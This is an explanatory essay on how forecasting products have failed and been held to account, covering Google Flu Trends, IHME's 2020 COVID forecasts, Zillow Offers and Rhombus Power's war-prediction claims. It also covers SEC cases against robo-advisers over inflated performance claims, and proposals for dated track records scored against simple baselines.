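Google's developers chose 45 search terms out of 50 million to fit 1,152 data points. Some terms could have matched by chance, but if the data points had been independent, the luckiest of 50 million random terms would have had a correlation of only about 0.16. The bigger danger was terms that rise every winter for reasons other than flu. Searches about high school basketball matched the flu season well, and the developers had to remove them by hand. A model that relies partly on such terms will do well until flu arrives at an unusual time. Within months, the H1N1 pandemic began in the spring of 2009, and Flu Trends badly underestimated its first wave. Google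 revised the model that September.

The later errors were overestimates. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Google's estimate of that winter's flu peak was about twice the CDC's. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) showed in *The Parable of Google Flu* that the problem began much earlier, with Flu Trends too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They also compared it with a simple model that used only the CDC's older figures and the time of year.

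| Method | Average error, in percentage points of doctor visits |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.49 |
| Older CDC figures and time of year | 0.31 |
| Both combined | 0.23 |

The simple model had 36% less error than Google's. Adding Google's estimates to the simple model cut its error by another quarter, so the searches contained information that the CDC's old figures lacked. Google published its estimates as a finished product, though they were more useful as one input to a model. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) later built a model called ARGO, which combined searches with past CDC figures and was continually refitted. It did much better than Flu Trends.

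The cause of the overestimates is less certain. Google blamed heavy news coverage of flu, which made healthy people search for it. Lazer and colleagues replied that this couldn't explain the overestimates of 2011–12, when there was no comparable scare. They suspected Google's changes to its search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting additional search terms, and in 2012 showing possible diagnoses for searches on symptoms such as fever and cough. Either change could lead someone with a cold to search for flu. Google had announced those two features, but it made many other adjustments that it never documented for users of Flu Trends, so outsiders couldn't test the explanation properly.

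Google also never published the 45 search terms. It had a fair reason to be cautious, since people could have distorted the estimates by searching for them. But the few example terms it did release were worse than none, because Lazer and colleagues found that they poorly matched both Google's estimates and the CDC's data.

It's hard to find anyone who lost money because of Google Flu Trends. The service was free, and the CDC never stopped collecting its own data. A clinic might have ordered too much vaccine or scheduled too many extra shifts in early 2013, but it would have had trouble proving that Google was the cause. Liability would therefore have achieved little. With a public track record, people could have spotted the problem early. Nearly everything needed for one was already public, because Google let people download its weekly estimates, but nobody was responsible for comparing them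 with the CDC's figures each week and publishing the errors beside a naive baseline. By early 2012, that record would have shown months of errors almost all in the same direction.

Google tried further revisions and stopped publishing estimates in August 2015. It passed the search data to a few research groups instead.

### The IHME model in spring 2020

IHME, a research institute at the University of Washington, released its first COVID-19 forecasts on March 26, 2020. They covered deaths and the need for hospital beds and ventilators in every US state over the next four months. Few other forecasts offered that much detail, and hospitals badly needed it.

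Most epidemic models follow people as they become infected, infect others and recover. IHME's first model skipped all that and fitted a curve to the death counts:

cumulative deaths at time t = (p / 2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))].

Here p is the eventual total, β is the date when daily deaths peak, α sets how fast the curve rises, and erf is a standard S-shaped function. Many states had recorded too few deaths to estimate all three unknowns. IHME therefore also used data from places where the epidemic was further along, at first mainly Wuhan, the only city whose first wave was over. It assumed that strict social distancing would bring a peak in American states about as fast as it had in Wuhan.

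The formula makes daily deaths follow a bell curve, so they must fall exactly as fast as they rose. If a state has had 1,000 deaths by the day of its peak, the model predicts only 1,000 more. If daily deaths were at half their peak ten days before it, the model predicts that they will be back to half ten days after it and down to a sixteenth after twenty. Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) warned about this shape in *Caution Warranted*, because a partly followed lockdown gives no reason to expect an epidemic to shrink as quickly as it grew. In much of the country, deaths levelled off and then declined slowly.

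The White House used IHME's forecasts almost at once. Deborah Birx, who coordinated its coronavirus task force, cited them at press briefings in late March. On April 9, a day after IHME lowered its central forecast to about 60,000 deaths, Anthony Fauci said on television that the final toll looked more like 60,000 than the 100,000 to 200,000 officials had been discussing.

| IHME release in 2020 | Forecast of US deaths in the first wave | 95% interval |
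|---|---|---|
| March 26 | 81,000 | 38,000 to 162,000 |
| April 8 | 60,000 | 31,000 to 127,000 |
| May 4 | 134,000 | 95,000 to 243,000 |

The country passed 60,000 deaths before the end of April and had more than 150,000 by early August. The first forecast's interval only just contained the August figure, and the April forecast, which used two more weeks of data, missed it. The extra data made the forecast worse because the curve extrapolated a slowdown in deaths into a steep decline.

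IHME could partly defend these misses because it had stated that its forecast assumed distancing would last until the end of May, and several states reopened before then. The Office for Budget Responsibility makes the same defence when ministers change their policy after it has published. That defence doesn't work for next-day forecasts, because a policy change today can't affect tomorrow's deaths. Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning as We Go*, therefore examined IHME's next-day forecasts for each state. The initial model's 95% intervals, which should miss 5% of the time, missed as much as 70% of the time.

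Some of those misses probably came from erratic reporting, such as counties that logged a weekend's deaths on Monday. But an interval for reported deaths has to allow for erratic reporting. A governor looking at the shaded band on IHME's chart would have thought the institute knew far more than it did. IHME's later releases had wider intervals, which contained more of the outcomes, but Marchant and colleagues found no improvement in the central forecasts. They questioned whether intervals that wide were useful for planning.

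Christopher Murray, IHME's director, told critics that hospitals need actual numbers to plan and that the institute would revise its numbers as evidence came in. Both points are reasonable, and IHME did make revisions. On May 4 it combined the curve with a model of how infection spreads, and the central forecast nearly doubled from roughly 72,000 deaths in late April. Murray attributed the increase to longer peaks, slower declines and more movement as states reopened. But Cramer and colleagues' evaluation of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub found that a later IHME model's forecast intervals were still far too narrow.

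The harm is even harder to trace than with Flu Trends, and far more serious if it was real. An official who believed the April forecast had reason to think the worst would soon be over. Nobody knows which decisions the forecast changed, or how many people, if any, died as a result. Holding IHME liable for its errors would also have been a bad idea in March 2020, because a university facing lawsuits would probably have published nothing.

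Openness worked better here than with Google. IHME posted dated forecasts for every state with their intervals, so outside statisticians found the fault within weeks rather than years. But officials relied on the numbers before anyone had checked them. The White House could have asked for the results of the first week's next-day forecasts, which a graduate student could have produced in an afternoon, before anyone quoted a four-month forecast on television.

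### Zillow Offers

Zillow bore most of the cost of its own forecasts. In 2018 the company, best known for the Zestimate, its free estimate of a house's sale price, began buying houses for cash, making light repairs and reselling them. For each purchase, it had to forecast the price it would get three to six months later. In February 2021 it began using the Zestimate as an opening cash offer on eligible homes in some cities.

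Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold 3,032. On November 2 it announced it was closing its home-buying business and wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for each house it held. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million on homes it had already committed to buying. It planned to lay off about a quarter of its staff, and its shares fell by about 25% the next day. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said home prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected.

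American house prices rose strongly throughout 2021. Zillow got into trouble because growth slowed over the summer, after it had paid prices that assumed faster growth, and because the houses it bought were not a random sample of those it had valued.

Suppose that a third of a company's offers are 6% too high, a third are exactly right and a third are 6% too low. The forecasts are unbiased. But owners know about the damp basement and the noisy neighbour, and they are much more likely to accept a generous offer. If 60% of the accepted offers come from the high group, 30% from the accurate one and 10% from the low one, the company overpays by

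0.6 × 6% + 0.3 × 0% − 0.1 × 6% = 3%

on average. That is $10,500 on a $350,000 house, which could easily be the whole profit. Economists call this adverse selection.

Competition also leads buyers to overpay. If Zillow and a rival such as Opendoor each value a house with independent errors with a standard deviation of 5%, and the owner takes the higher bid, the winning valuation is on average 2.8% too high. A buyer can protect itself by bidding below its estimate, but then it buys fewer houses, and Zillow was trying to grow quickly.

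Zillow published the Zestimate's median error, which in 2021 was 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for other homes. Much of the difference comes from the seller's asking price, which the model can use once a house is listed, just as an agent with access to the market's odds can improve its accuracy by using them. The error that mattered to Zillow Offers was on houses whose owners accepted its offers, and neither figure measures it. That error can grow while the median error across all houses stays the same.

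Zillow's loss fell on its shareholders and on the employees who lost their jobs. Many of the people who sold homes to Zillow that summer profited from its bad forecast, unlike the Australian councils that bought AAA-rated notes which later failed.

Shareholders sued Zillow in federal court in Seattle, alleging that the company credited its improving profits to better pricing and operations when much of the gain came from rising house prices and cutting repair costs. They also allege that managers added money to the algorithm's figures to win more houses, in a push known inside the company as Project Ketchup. They do not claim that Zillow owes them money because its price forecasts were wrong. The court refused to dismiss the case in 2022. In August 2024 it certified a class of shareholders, allowing them to sue together, and Zillow appealed the certification. Neither of the court's rulings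 decided whether Zillow had misled anyone.

If the allegation about added money is true, the algorithm is only partly to blame, because people overrode it in the direction that lost money. An honest record would have included the model's forecast, Zillow's offer and the resale price for each house. Readers could then have measured the managers' changes by comparing the forecast with the offer, and the model's error by comparing the forecast with the resale price. Quarterly averages of these figures would have been enough to warn investors before November.

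It also isn't clear that better forecasting would have saved the business. Opendoor, which kept buying houses after Zillow left, lost more than $1 billion in 2022, when the housing market weakened.

### Rhombus Power's predictions of war

Rhombus Power is a California company that sells AI tools to the US military and its allies. On October 29, 2026, the news division of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog group, published an investigation of the company titled *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI*. According to the investigation, Rhombus claimed to have predicted North Korean missile launches, Iranian attacks and clashes on the China-India border, often weeks ahead. Its best-known claim was that it had foreseen Russia's February 2022 full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

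That claim has circulated in several versions. Fortune (2024) reported as fact that Rhombus had predicted the invasion with 80% certainty four months in advance. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump’s Defense Department* applied the 80% certainty to the invasion's start date and said the prediction was right to within a day. POGO quotes the chief executive, Anshu Roy, saying that the system had forecast the attack "months in advance almost to the day". It also quotes him writing to Ukraine's defence minister that the system was "accurate within 12 hours".

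Giving an 80% chance in October 2021 that Russia would invade that winter is a different forecast from naming the day. The first was bold but sensible, while naming the day four months ahead would be astonishing, since the Russian government may not have chosen it yet. Calculating a Brier score for either forecast would require its exact wording, its deadline and proof of when Rhombus wrote it, most of which one dated document would provide.

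Even the strongest version of the claim would show only one correct prediction, and others also foresaw the invasion. *The Washington Post* later reported that intelligence chiefs had briefed President Biden on Russia's plans in October 2021, about when Rhombus is supposed to have made its prediction. On February 18, 2022, Biden said publicly that Russia would invade within the week, and The Intercept (2022) noted that he was right. A military command considering Rhombus's product needed to know what it added to the warnings the government already had.

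Roy also said in a podcast interview, according to The New Republic, that about 25,000 of the roughly 32,000 predictions made in 2023 by Ambient, the company's forecasting product, were accurate. That is 78%, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. If a country launches missiles on 30 days of the year, someone who predicts "no launch" every morning will be right 92% of the time. An accuracy of 78% would be terrible on questions like that, but extraordinary for predicting the exact week of a border clash.

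POGO concludes that Rhombus often failed to deliver what it advertised. The strength of POGO's evidence varies, as does the credibility of each side's statements.

| Statement | Who makes it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The tools often fell short of the pitch | POGO, citing former employees, officials, emails and military assessments | A journalist's finding |
| Rhombus tried to use its ties to senior leaders to paper over product failures | Staff from at least one military command | Their belief, as reported |
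| Rhombus mishandled classified information to "falsely inflate" what its products sold overseas could do | A former vice president, in a lawsuit filed in summer 2026 | An allegation |
| An outside law firm found no evidence to corroborate the former vice president | A Rhombus spokesperson | The company's account |

The military assessments matter most, because they came from people who had used the product and had less reason to exaggerate than a company selling it or a former executive suing it. But a tool can fall short for reasons unrelated to forecasting, such as being slow, hard to use or missing features that a command had paid for. An assessment tests the company's predictions only if somebody wrote them down beforehand and checked them afterwards. The law firm's review also leaves open whether the predictions were accurate, since Rhombus cites it in answer to the former vice president's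 allegations.

None of this is a court ruling that Rhombus deceived its customers. In November, Federal News Network discussed the story with Kyle Rempfer, who wrote the investigation, in *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (2026). The headline rightly phrased the charge as a question.

Rhombus relied partly on famous supporters for credibility that should have come from a track record. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, advised the company and wrote in 2023 that it was helping to warn the US authorities about movements of nuclear weapons. She was also managing partner of WestExec Advisors, a consultancy that helped Rhombus pitch to military leaders. POGO quotes an email in which Roy asked her to help secure full funding from Special Operations Command and suggested that she talk to its commander. According to the same investigation, military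 officials told Rhombus staff several times to stop going around the official contracting process.

Repetition also helped the Ukraine story seem credible. In April 2025, SCSP (2025), a nonprofit that promotes American competitiveness in AI, wrote that reports of commercial AI predicting events before the invasion had increased interest in using AI for early warning. Rhombus was the lead sponsor of SCSP's expo that June, and Roy gave his 25,000 figure on SCSP's podcast. Sponsoring an expo isn't improper, but a buyer who came across the story in a magazine, in a policy report and at a conference might have taken these as three independent confirmations when all of them could have originated with the company.

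People can also mistake government use of one product for evidence about another. *Quantitative Augmentation of Enterprise-Level Decision Making*, a catalogue entry from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, describes a Rhombus platform that defence offices have used since 2020 to help with budgeting and other decisions. The platform may do this very well, but that would be little evidence that another product can predict an invasion.

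Taxpayers stand to lose money if the predictions don't work. Rhombus has held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, though the amount paid may be lower and the contract covers more than forecasting. American taxpayers have also financed a sale of its tools to a foreign military. A military mistake would be worse than the lost money, such as a commander moving forces because of a false alarm or not moving them because the system gave no warning.

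Much of this work is too secret for a public record, but a command could keep a private one. Before signing a contract, it could write 70 questions about the next three months and have Rhombus submit a dated probability for each. Its own analysts would answer the same questions without seeing Rhombus's figures, and an office with no stake in the contract would score both. Seventy questions are roughly enough to detect a 0.05 difference in Brier score if they are spread over many countries and subjects. Rhombus makes almost 90 predictions a day, so answering them should be little extra work.

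The scoring office would need to be independent. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* warns that industry leaders are taking a larger part in setting policy on how the military buys, tests and oversees the technologies they profit from. Later penalties could help deter exaggeration, as financial regulators have tried to do with false claims in investment advisers' advertising. But a trial costs little and would have answered the question before the money was spent.

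### What case reports cannot show

These cases don't show how often forecasting products fail. Google Flu Trends and Zillow Offers are famous because they went wrong, while a model that predicts hospital admissions tolerably well for ten years doesn't get written up in *Science*. Twenty well-documented failures could come from 40 products or from 20,000, and the remedy that makes sense in the first situation could be a waste of money in the second.

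Many failures go unreported. Outsiders found Google's errors because the CDC publishes flu figures, and IHME's because states publish death counts. Zillow had to tell its shareholders about the write-down because it was a listed company. A private fund that loses its clients' money on a bad model may close without explaining why, and a retailer that orders too many coats because of a software forecast will probably never mention the software. Documented failures therefore come mostly from products whose outcomes somebody was already recording. Those products may well be better than the ones nobody checks.

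Vendors' success stories have the opposite bias. Rhombus talks about Ukraine but says much less about the roughly 7,000 predictions in 2023 that, by its chief executive's own figures, were wrong.

Case reports are also weak evidence about causes. Google can't rerun the winter of 2012 without the changes to its search engine, and Zillow can't repeat its summer with the same model and more cautious managers. People tend to repeat the explanation that makes the best story, and "the algorithm failed" is a better story than a dispute over how much managers added to its offers. But a case can prove that something is possible. Flu Trends showed that a large and capable company can fail to notice on its own that its forecasts have been too high for two years.

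To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to list products at launch and follow all of them. They would also have to define failure in advance. IHME's March forecast, for example, failed if judged by its central number, but not if judged by whether its interval contained the eventual death toll. If eight of 100 products failed within three years, the estimated failure rate would be 8%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 15%. That estimate is imprecise, but it would be far more useful to a regulator than another example of a well-known failure.

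## How regulators have treated robo-advisers and performance claims

Outsiders caught Google's and IHME's errors by comparing forecasts with public data. A financial regulator can also demand a firm's client accounts, emails and internal analyses. Since 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has used these powers on several robo-advisers, and its published orders describe what the firms told clients and what they were actually doing. The SEC penalized the firms for hiding conflicts of interest and for making claims they couldn't support, but it doesn't seem to have penalized any of them for wrong forecasts alone.

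### What a robo-adviser owes its clients

An American robo-adviser is legally an investment adviser. Like a human adviser, it has a fiduciary duty to serve the client's interest with care and loyalty. The duty comes from the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, as the Supreme Court interpreted it in 1963. Loyalty requires the adviser to avoid conflicts of interest or disclose them fully. Care requires, among other things, advice that suits the client and has a reasonable basis.

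In February 2017 the SEC's staff published guidance on how these duties apply to software. Dechert's *SEC Staff Issues Guidance Update and Investor Bulletin on “Robo-Advisers”* (2017) summarises what it says about disclosure, suitability and compliance. Carlton Fields' *SEC Guidance Seeks Enhanced Disclosures by Robo-Advisers* lists the suggested disclosures, which include a statement that an algorithm manages the account and a description of what the algorithm does. The staff also wanted firms to explain the algorithm's assumptions and limits, and to check that their questionnaires gather enough information to advise someone they never meet.

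The guidance suggests that firms test the code before and after launch to make sure it performs as they have described, but it doesn't suggest publishing the results. A client could therefore read every recommended disclosure, understand roughly how the software works, and still not know whether its past forecasts of share and bond returns were accurate.

European rules focus on suitability. Before advising a client or managing a portfolio, a firm in the European Union must find out what the client knows about investing, how much they could afford to lose and what they want the money for. Under EU law, automating this assessment doesn't reduce the firm's responsibility for it. In May 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) applied the same principle to AI, saying that a firm's management is responsible for the firm's decisions whether people or AI tools make them.

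The UK kept similar suitability rules after leaving the EU. The Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. It has also designed a service called "targeted support", due to start in April 2026, which lets firms make suggestions to groups of customers in similar circumstances without fully assessing each person. Software can do this cheaply, but a customer who differs from the group in some way the firm never asked about could get a poor suggestion.

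A portfolio can be suitable and still rest on a bad forecast. In 2022 American bonds lost about 13%, so many cautious savers lost money on portfolios that were suitable when they bought them. Suitability rules protect clients from taking risks they can't afford, but not from an adviser who misjudges how large the risks are.

### What the Marketing Rule demands

The SEC's Marketing Rule is the closest thing the United States has to a track-record law for forecasts sold to investors. The SEC adopted it in December 2020, and advisers have had to comply since November 2022. The rule applies to advertisements. Dechert's *SEC Adopts Modernized Investment Adviser Marketing Rule Governing Advertisements and Solicitation* (2020) explains that these are mainly communications to more than one person that offer advice about securities. The rule's text, in the SEC's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021),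 sets different conditions for different kinds of performance.

| What the adviser wants to advertise | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Returns before fees | Returns after fees, shown at least as prominently |
| Returns of an actual portfolio | Results for one, five and ten years, or since the portfolio began |
| Returns of some similar portfolios | All similar portfolios, unless leaving some out doesn't materially improve the result |
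| Returns of part of a portfolio | The whole portfolio's returns, or a prompt offer to provide them |
| Hypothetical performance | Procedures to keep it relevant to the intended audience, and an explanation of its assumptions, risks and limits |

Hypothetical performance means returns that no actual client account earned. Troutman Pepper's *The SEC's New Marketing Rule* notes that this includes backtests, model portfolios and projected returns. A robo-adviser that advertises an expected return of 7% a year is making a forecast, so it has to explain how it arrived at that figure.

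An adviser also can't state a material fact in an advertisement unless it reasonably believes it can substantiate the fact if the SEC asks. This more general condition may matter more to forecasters, because "our model beats the experts" and "our forecasts are 90% accurate" are both statements of fact.

The conditions for actual returns make it hard for an adviser to pick a flattering year or a lucky group of clients, which covers some of what a usable track record needs. But the rule doesn't require a baseline or an outsider's time-stamp. It is weakest for hypothetical performance, where selection is easiest. Hypothetical performance is exempt from the fixed periods and from the duty to include all similar portfolios, and the text doesn't expressly require an adviser to disclose how many backtests it ran before choosing one. An adviser that advertised only its luckiest backtest would still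 have to argue that this was fair and balanced, as the rule requires of all performance.

In January 2026, the SEC's staff gave advisers more flexibility in advertising past returns when new clients will pay higher fees than past clients did. For example, if a strategy earned 8% before fees, and past clients paid 0.25% while new ones will pay 0.75%, showing the 7.75% that past clients received would overstate the return at the new fee. Many advisers had read a footnote in the SEC's release as requiring them to recalculate the return with the higher fee. The staff said they could show the effect of the difference in other ways, as long as the result isn't misleading, according to Dechert's *Practical Takeaways from SEC's Latest Marketing FAQs*.

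EU law deals with forecasts more directly than US law does. A firm that gives retail clients a forecast of returns can't base it on simulated past performance. The forecast must rest on reasonable assumptions supported by objective data, and it must show what could happen in both good and bad markets. In the United States, an adviser can base a projection on a backtest if it explains how it did so.

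### Which forecasts the rule misses

The Marketing Rule covers only advisers that have registered with the SEC or are required to. There were 15,555 of them in September 2023, according to the SEC's *Supporting Statement, Rule 206(4)-1*. A company that forecasts house prices, epidemics or wars isn't advising anyone about securities, so neither the Zestimate nor Rhombus's claims about Ukraine would fall under the rule.

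FINRA, the industry body that oversees stockbrokers, has separate rules for them and has traditionally been stricter about projected returns. It has proposed moving its rules on projections closer to the Marketing Rule. Bartmann, Grossetti and colleagues point out that brokers would also need a "reasonable basis" for the assumptions behind a projection. This requirement addresses the quality of a forecast slightly more directly than a duty to explain the assumptions.

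Another gap is that the rule leaves out most one-to-one communications, as Pickard Djinis and Pisarri's *Adviser Marketing* (2021) describes. It normally does cover those that include hypothetical performance, unless the client asked for the figures without prompting. An adviser's chatbot could therefore produce a new backtest for every client who requests one, and each might fall outside the rule. However, Pickard Djinis and Pisarri warn that advisers who paste the same material into many personal messages are still advertising. Whether a chatbot's answers would count as personal messages or advertising probably depends on how much they vary.

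LexBlog notes that the definition of hypothetical performance also excludes interactive analysis tools. These are calculators that let a client enter savings, age and a mix of investments and see the chance of, for example, having enough money to retire at 65. The adviser has to describe the method and its limits and say that the results are hypothetical. The adviser doesn't have to report whether 80% of the earlier clients who were shown an 80% chance of success succeeded, although a firm with 20 years of records could begin to check.

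The largest gap in the rule is that an adviser that advertises no performance doesn't have to show any. A firm with a terrible record can leave it out of its advertising and compete on low fees or a pleasant app.

### Hedgeable's index and Titan's projection

The SEC brought its first two cases against robo-advisers in December 2018. One was against Hedgeable, a small New York firm with about $81 million in client assets, which had published a "Robo-Index" comparing its clients' returns with those of two competitors.

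| Return for 2014 and 2015 | As advertised, "annualized" | Correctly annualised |
|---|---|---|
| Hedgeable's clients | 4.2% | 2.07% |
| The two competitors | −0.53% | −0.266% |

Hedgeable published its total return over two years as its return per year, which doubled its apparent lead from about 2.3 percentage points a year to 4.7. The SEC's *In the Matter of Hedgeable, Inc* (2018) describes a worse problem with the figures. Hedgeable calculated its return from 22 client accounts in 2014 and 38 in 2015, and left out 1,104 others. It disclosed that it counted only accounts that clients had kept for a full calendar year, but not that this excluded more than 96% of its client accounts.

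Clients who stay all year are probably happier with their returns than clients who leave, so the rule for choosing accounts favoured Hedgeable even if nobody picked the accounts by hand. In its order, the SEC said only that the remaining clients were likely to have done better than average, but in its press release it stated this as fact (SEC, 2018). The order doesn't give the combined return for all clients, so readers can't tell how large the distortion was. Hedgeable couldn't produce the data behind its clients' returns.

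Hedgeable estimated its competitors' returns. It started opening accounts on their websites to see which funds they recommended, then guessed how they would have traded. It missed changes one competitor made to its portfolios and wrongly assumed this competitor rebalanced every quarter. Hedgeable, which was already closing its advisory business, paid $80,000.

Titan, an investment app, made a more spectacular claim. In 2021 and 2022 it advertised "annualized" returns as high as 2,700% for a cryptocurrency strategy. According to the SEC (2023), the figure assumed that the strategy's first three weeks would repeat for a whole year, and Titan had not said so. The arithmetic shows how little evidence this took. Growth of 2,700% multiplies an investment by 28, and a year has about 17.3 periods of three weeks, so the strategy had to grow by a factor of

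28^(1/17.3) ≈ 1.21

in each one. A gain of about 21% in three weeks is quite ordinary for cryptocurrencies, which can lose as much in the next three.

Titan agreed to pay an $850,000 penalty and $192,454 in profits and interest to settle the case, which also covered several unrelated failings. It was the SEC's first case under the amended Marketing Rule. The SEC didn't mention the strategy's later performance in its announcement, because the advertisement would have been misleading even if the strategy had returned 2,700%.

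### Forecasters without the advertised AI

In March 2024 the SEC settled with two firms that had claimed to use AI they didn't have. Delphia, based in Toronto, said it fed clients' data into a model that could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". Davis Polk's *Investment Management Funds Regulatory Update March 2024* (2024) adds that the data was supposed to include clients' social media, bank and card records. Delphia had tried to build such a system and failed. It admitted this to SEC examiners in 2021 but kept advertising the system until 2023. It paid $225,000 to settle.

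Global Predictions, a San Francisco firm that called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", paid $175,000. Of the firms in these cases, it most resembles a modern forecasting vendor. Its undated hiring page describes a model that draws on 52,000 data series to make forecasts 2 to 12 months ahead for policymakers, companies and investment managers. The firm also publicly claimed that its models were "outperforming IMF forecasts by 34%".

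That claim is the closest any of these cases comes to addressing forecast accuracy. Thirty-four per cent could mean that the model's average error on economic growth was about 1 percentage point when the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) was 1.5. It could also mean that the model's forecasts were closer more often, or that they were better for one country in one quarter. Global Predictions didn't say what the figure measured and had kept no documents to support it, and the SEC objected to both. The SEC didn't compare the accuracy of the firm's forecasts with that of the IMF's. The claim could conceivably have been true, and if it was, a dated list of forecasts would have let the firm show that quickly.

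The SEC (2024) called exaggerated claims about using AI "AI washing". These claims are relatively easy to disprove, since an examiner can ask to see the algorithm. Claims about accuracy are harder to check, and AI firms with working models are much more likely to make them.

### Cash that paid the adviser

The other 2018 case, against Wealthfront, concerned a service rather than a forecast. The company, which managed more than $11 billion, offered to sell clients' losing investments to reduce their tax bills. American tax law disallows the loss in a wash sale, where the investor buys substantially the same security within 30 days before or after selling. Wealthfront told clients it would monitor every account for wash sales but didn't, and over more than three years they occurred in at least 31% of the accounts using the service. It paid $250,000, partly for unrelated advertising violations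 such as retweeting clients' praise.

Charles Schwab's case was hundreds of times larger. Its robo-adviser, launched in 2015, charged no advisory fee. It kept between 6% and 29.4% of each portfolio in cash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

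If a client has $50,000, with 29.4% of it in cash, and the bank earns two percentage points more on the cash than it pays the client, the bank makes $294 a year, or 0.59% of the portfolio. That is more than many robo-advisers openly charge.

Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" set the amount of cash in their robo-adviser portfolios. Its own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would lower clients' returns without lowering their risk, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay harmed clients $187 million, made up of a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in profits and interest. The SEC penalised Schwab for telling clients something more flattering than its internal forecast, which they would have wanted to see, and did not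 fault the forecast itself.

Schwab clients had sued to recover money, but a federal judge dismissed their class action six days before the company settled with the SEC, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Slams Schwab for $186M Over Misleading 'No Hidden Fee' Ads* (2022).

Ally Invest did something similar for longer and paid far less. From September 2019 it offered a robo-adviser account with no advisory fee and 30% of the money in cash, and for three years it recommended this account to new robo-adviser clients by default. An outside broker held the cash and passed part of the interest to an Ally affiliate. Ally told clients that the cash was a buffer against risk, but not that it had chosen 30% partly to replace the fees it wasn't charging, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026).

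Until October 2022 Ally also said that it managed portfolios according to Modern Portfolio Theory, a standard method for choosing investments with the highest expected return for a given risk. It used the theory only for the 70% in securities. A reader who knew the theory would have assumed that the 30% in cash was also based on a forecast of risk and return, when it was a business decision.

Ally paid a $500,000 penalty to the US Treasury. The order required it to send affected clients a copy, but not to pay them anything. The SEC didn't object to the 30% itself. Ally ended the violation in August 2025 by describing the conflict in a regulatory filing, which most of the novice investors it had set out to attract probably won't read.

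### Whether anyone paid for a bad forecast

| Firm and year | Payment | Undisclosed conflict | False or unsupported claim | Inaccurate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedgeable, 2018 | $80,000 | no | yes | no |
| Wealthfront, 2018 | $250,000 | payments to bloggers | yes | no |
| Schwab, 2022 | $187 million | yes | yes | no |
| Titan, 2023 | $1.04 million | no | yes | no |
| Delphia, 2024 | $225,000 | no | yes | no |
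| Global Predictions, 2024 | $175,000 | no | yes | no |
| Ally Invest, 2026 | $500,000 | yes | yes | no |

Schwab paid almost 99% of the total. It had far more clients than the others and had earned a lot from the conflict of interest, so we can't conclude from the table that the SEC generally treats conflicts more severely than false claims, and Ally's case suggests the opposite.

Several of these firms did publish wrong numbers, so the column of noes is less obvious than it looks. Hedgeable's case comes closest to being an exception, because the SEC treated its careless estimates of competitors' returns as violations in their own right. But these were estimates of past returns, made in an advertisement. If Hedgeable had calculated everything correctly and then lost its clients' money in 2016, the SEC's order would not have covered those losses.

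In two older SEC cases, against conventional fund managers, the models themselves were defective. In 2011 AXA Rosenberg agreed to pay $242 million over a coding error that had disabled part of its investment model's risk controls. In 2018 four Transamerica companies agreed to pay about $97 million after selling funds based on error-filled models built by an inexperienced analyst. Most of the money in both cases went to investors. Both groups had also learned of the errors and failed to tell investors promptly, so neither case shows how the SEC would treat a firm that disclosed a serious bug as soon as it found it.

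The SEC's orders against Hedgeable and Ally rest on a section of the Advisers Act that requires proof of negligence, but not of intent to deceive. A forecasting vendor subject to that section could therefore be penalised for advertising accuracy figures it had never checked, even if everyone at the company believed them.

To bring a case over a careless forecast that involved no false claim, the SEC would have to rely on the duty of care, which it seems reluctant to use. Stradley Ronon's *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty* notes that the Ally case relied on the duty to disclose conflicts. The same is true of all but one of the fiduciary cases the SEC has brought under its current chairman, Paul Atkins.

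This restraint is reasonable because punishing wrong forecasts would mostly punish bad luck, and advisers would respond by making vague forecasts or none. But it also means the SEC is unlikely to act against a consistently terrible forecaster who is honest and has no conflicts of interest. All seven firms settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no judge has ruled on how far the SEC's reasoning extends.

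### The proposal to neutralise conflicts

In July 2023 the SEC proposed going beyond disclosure. Its proposal would have required advisers and brokers that used predictive technology with investors to look for conflicts of interest and "eliminate, or neutralize the effect of" any that put the firm's interests ahead of the client's (SEC, 2023). Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman, argued that modern models can predict how individuals will respond, so a firm could easily tune its software to benefit itself.

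Suppose a trading app earns money on every trade and uses a model to predict which notification will get a customer to trade. A disclosure rule would require the firm to tell customers that it profits from trading, but the SEC's proposal might have required it to stop the model from learning which messages produce the most trades. Firms would also have had to keep records of how they complied, according to the SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, supported the proposal in *SEC’s Predictive Data Analytics Rule Will Help Eliminate Conflicts Of Interest* (2024), arguing that firms already use such prompts to make people trade too much.

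Markets Media counted nearly 100 written submissions on the SEC's predictive data analytics proposal, mostly from institutions and trade groups that strongly opposed it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Trades Letter to SEC on Predictive Data Analytics Proposal* called the rule "unnecessary, inadequately reasoned, and fatally flawed" and asked the SEC to withdraw it.

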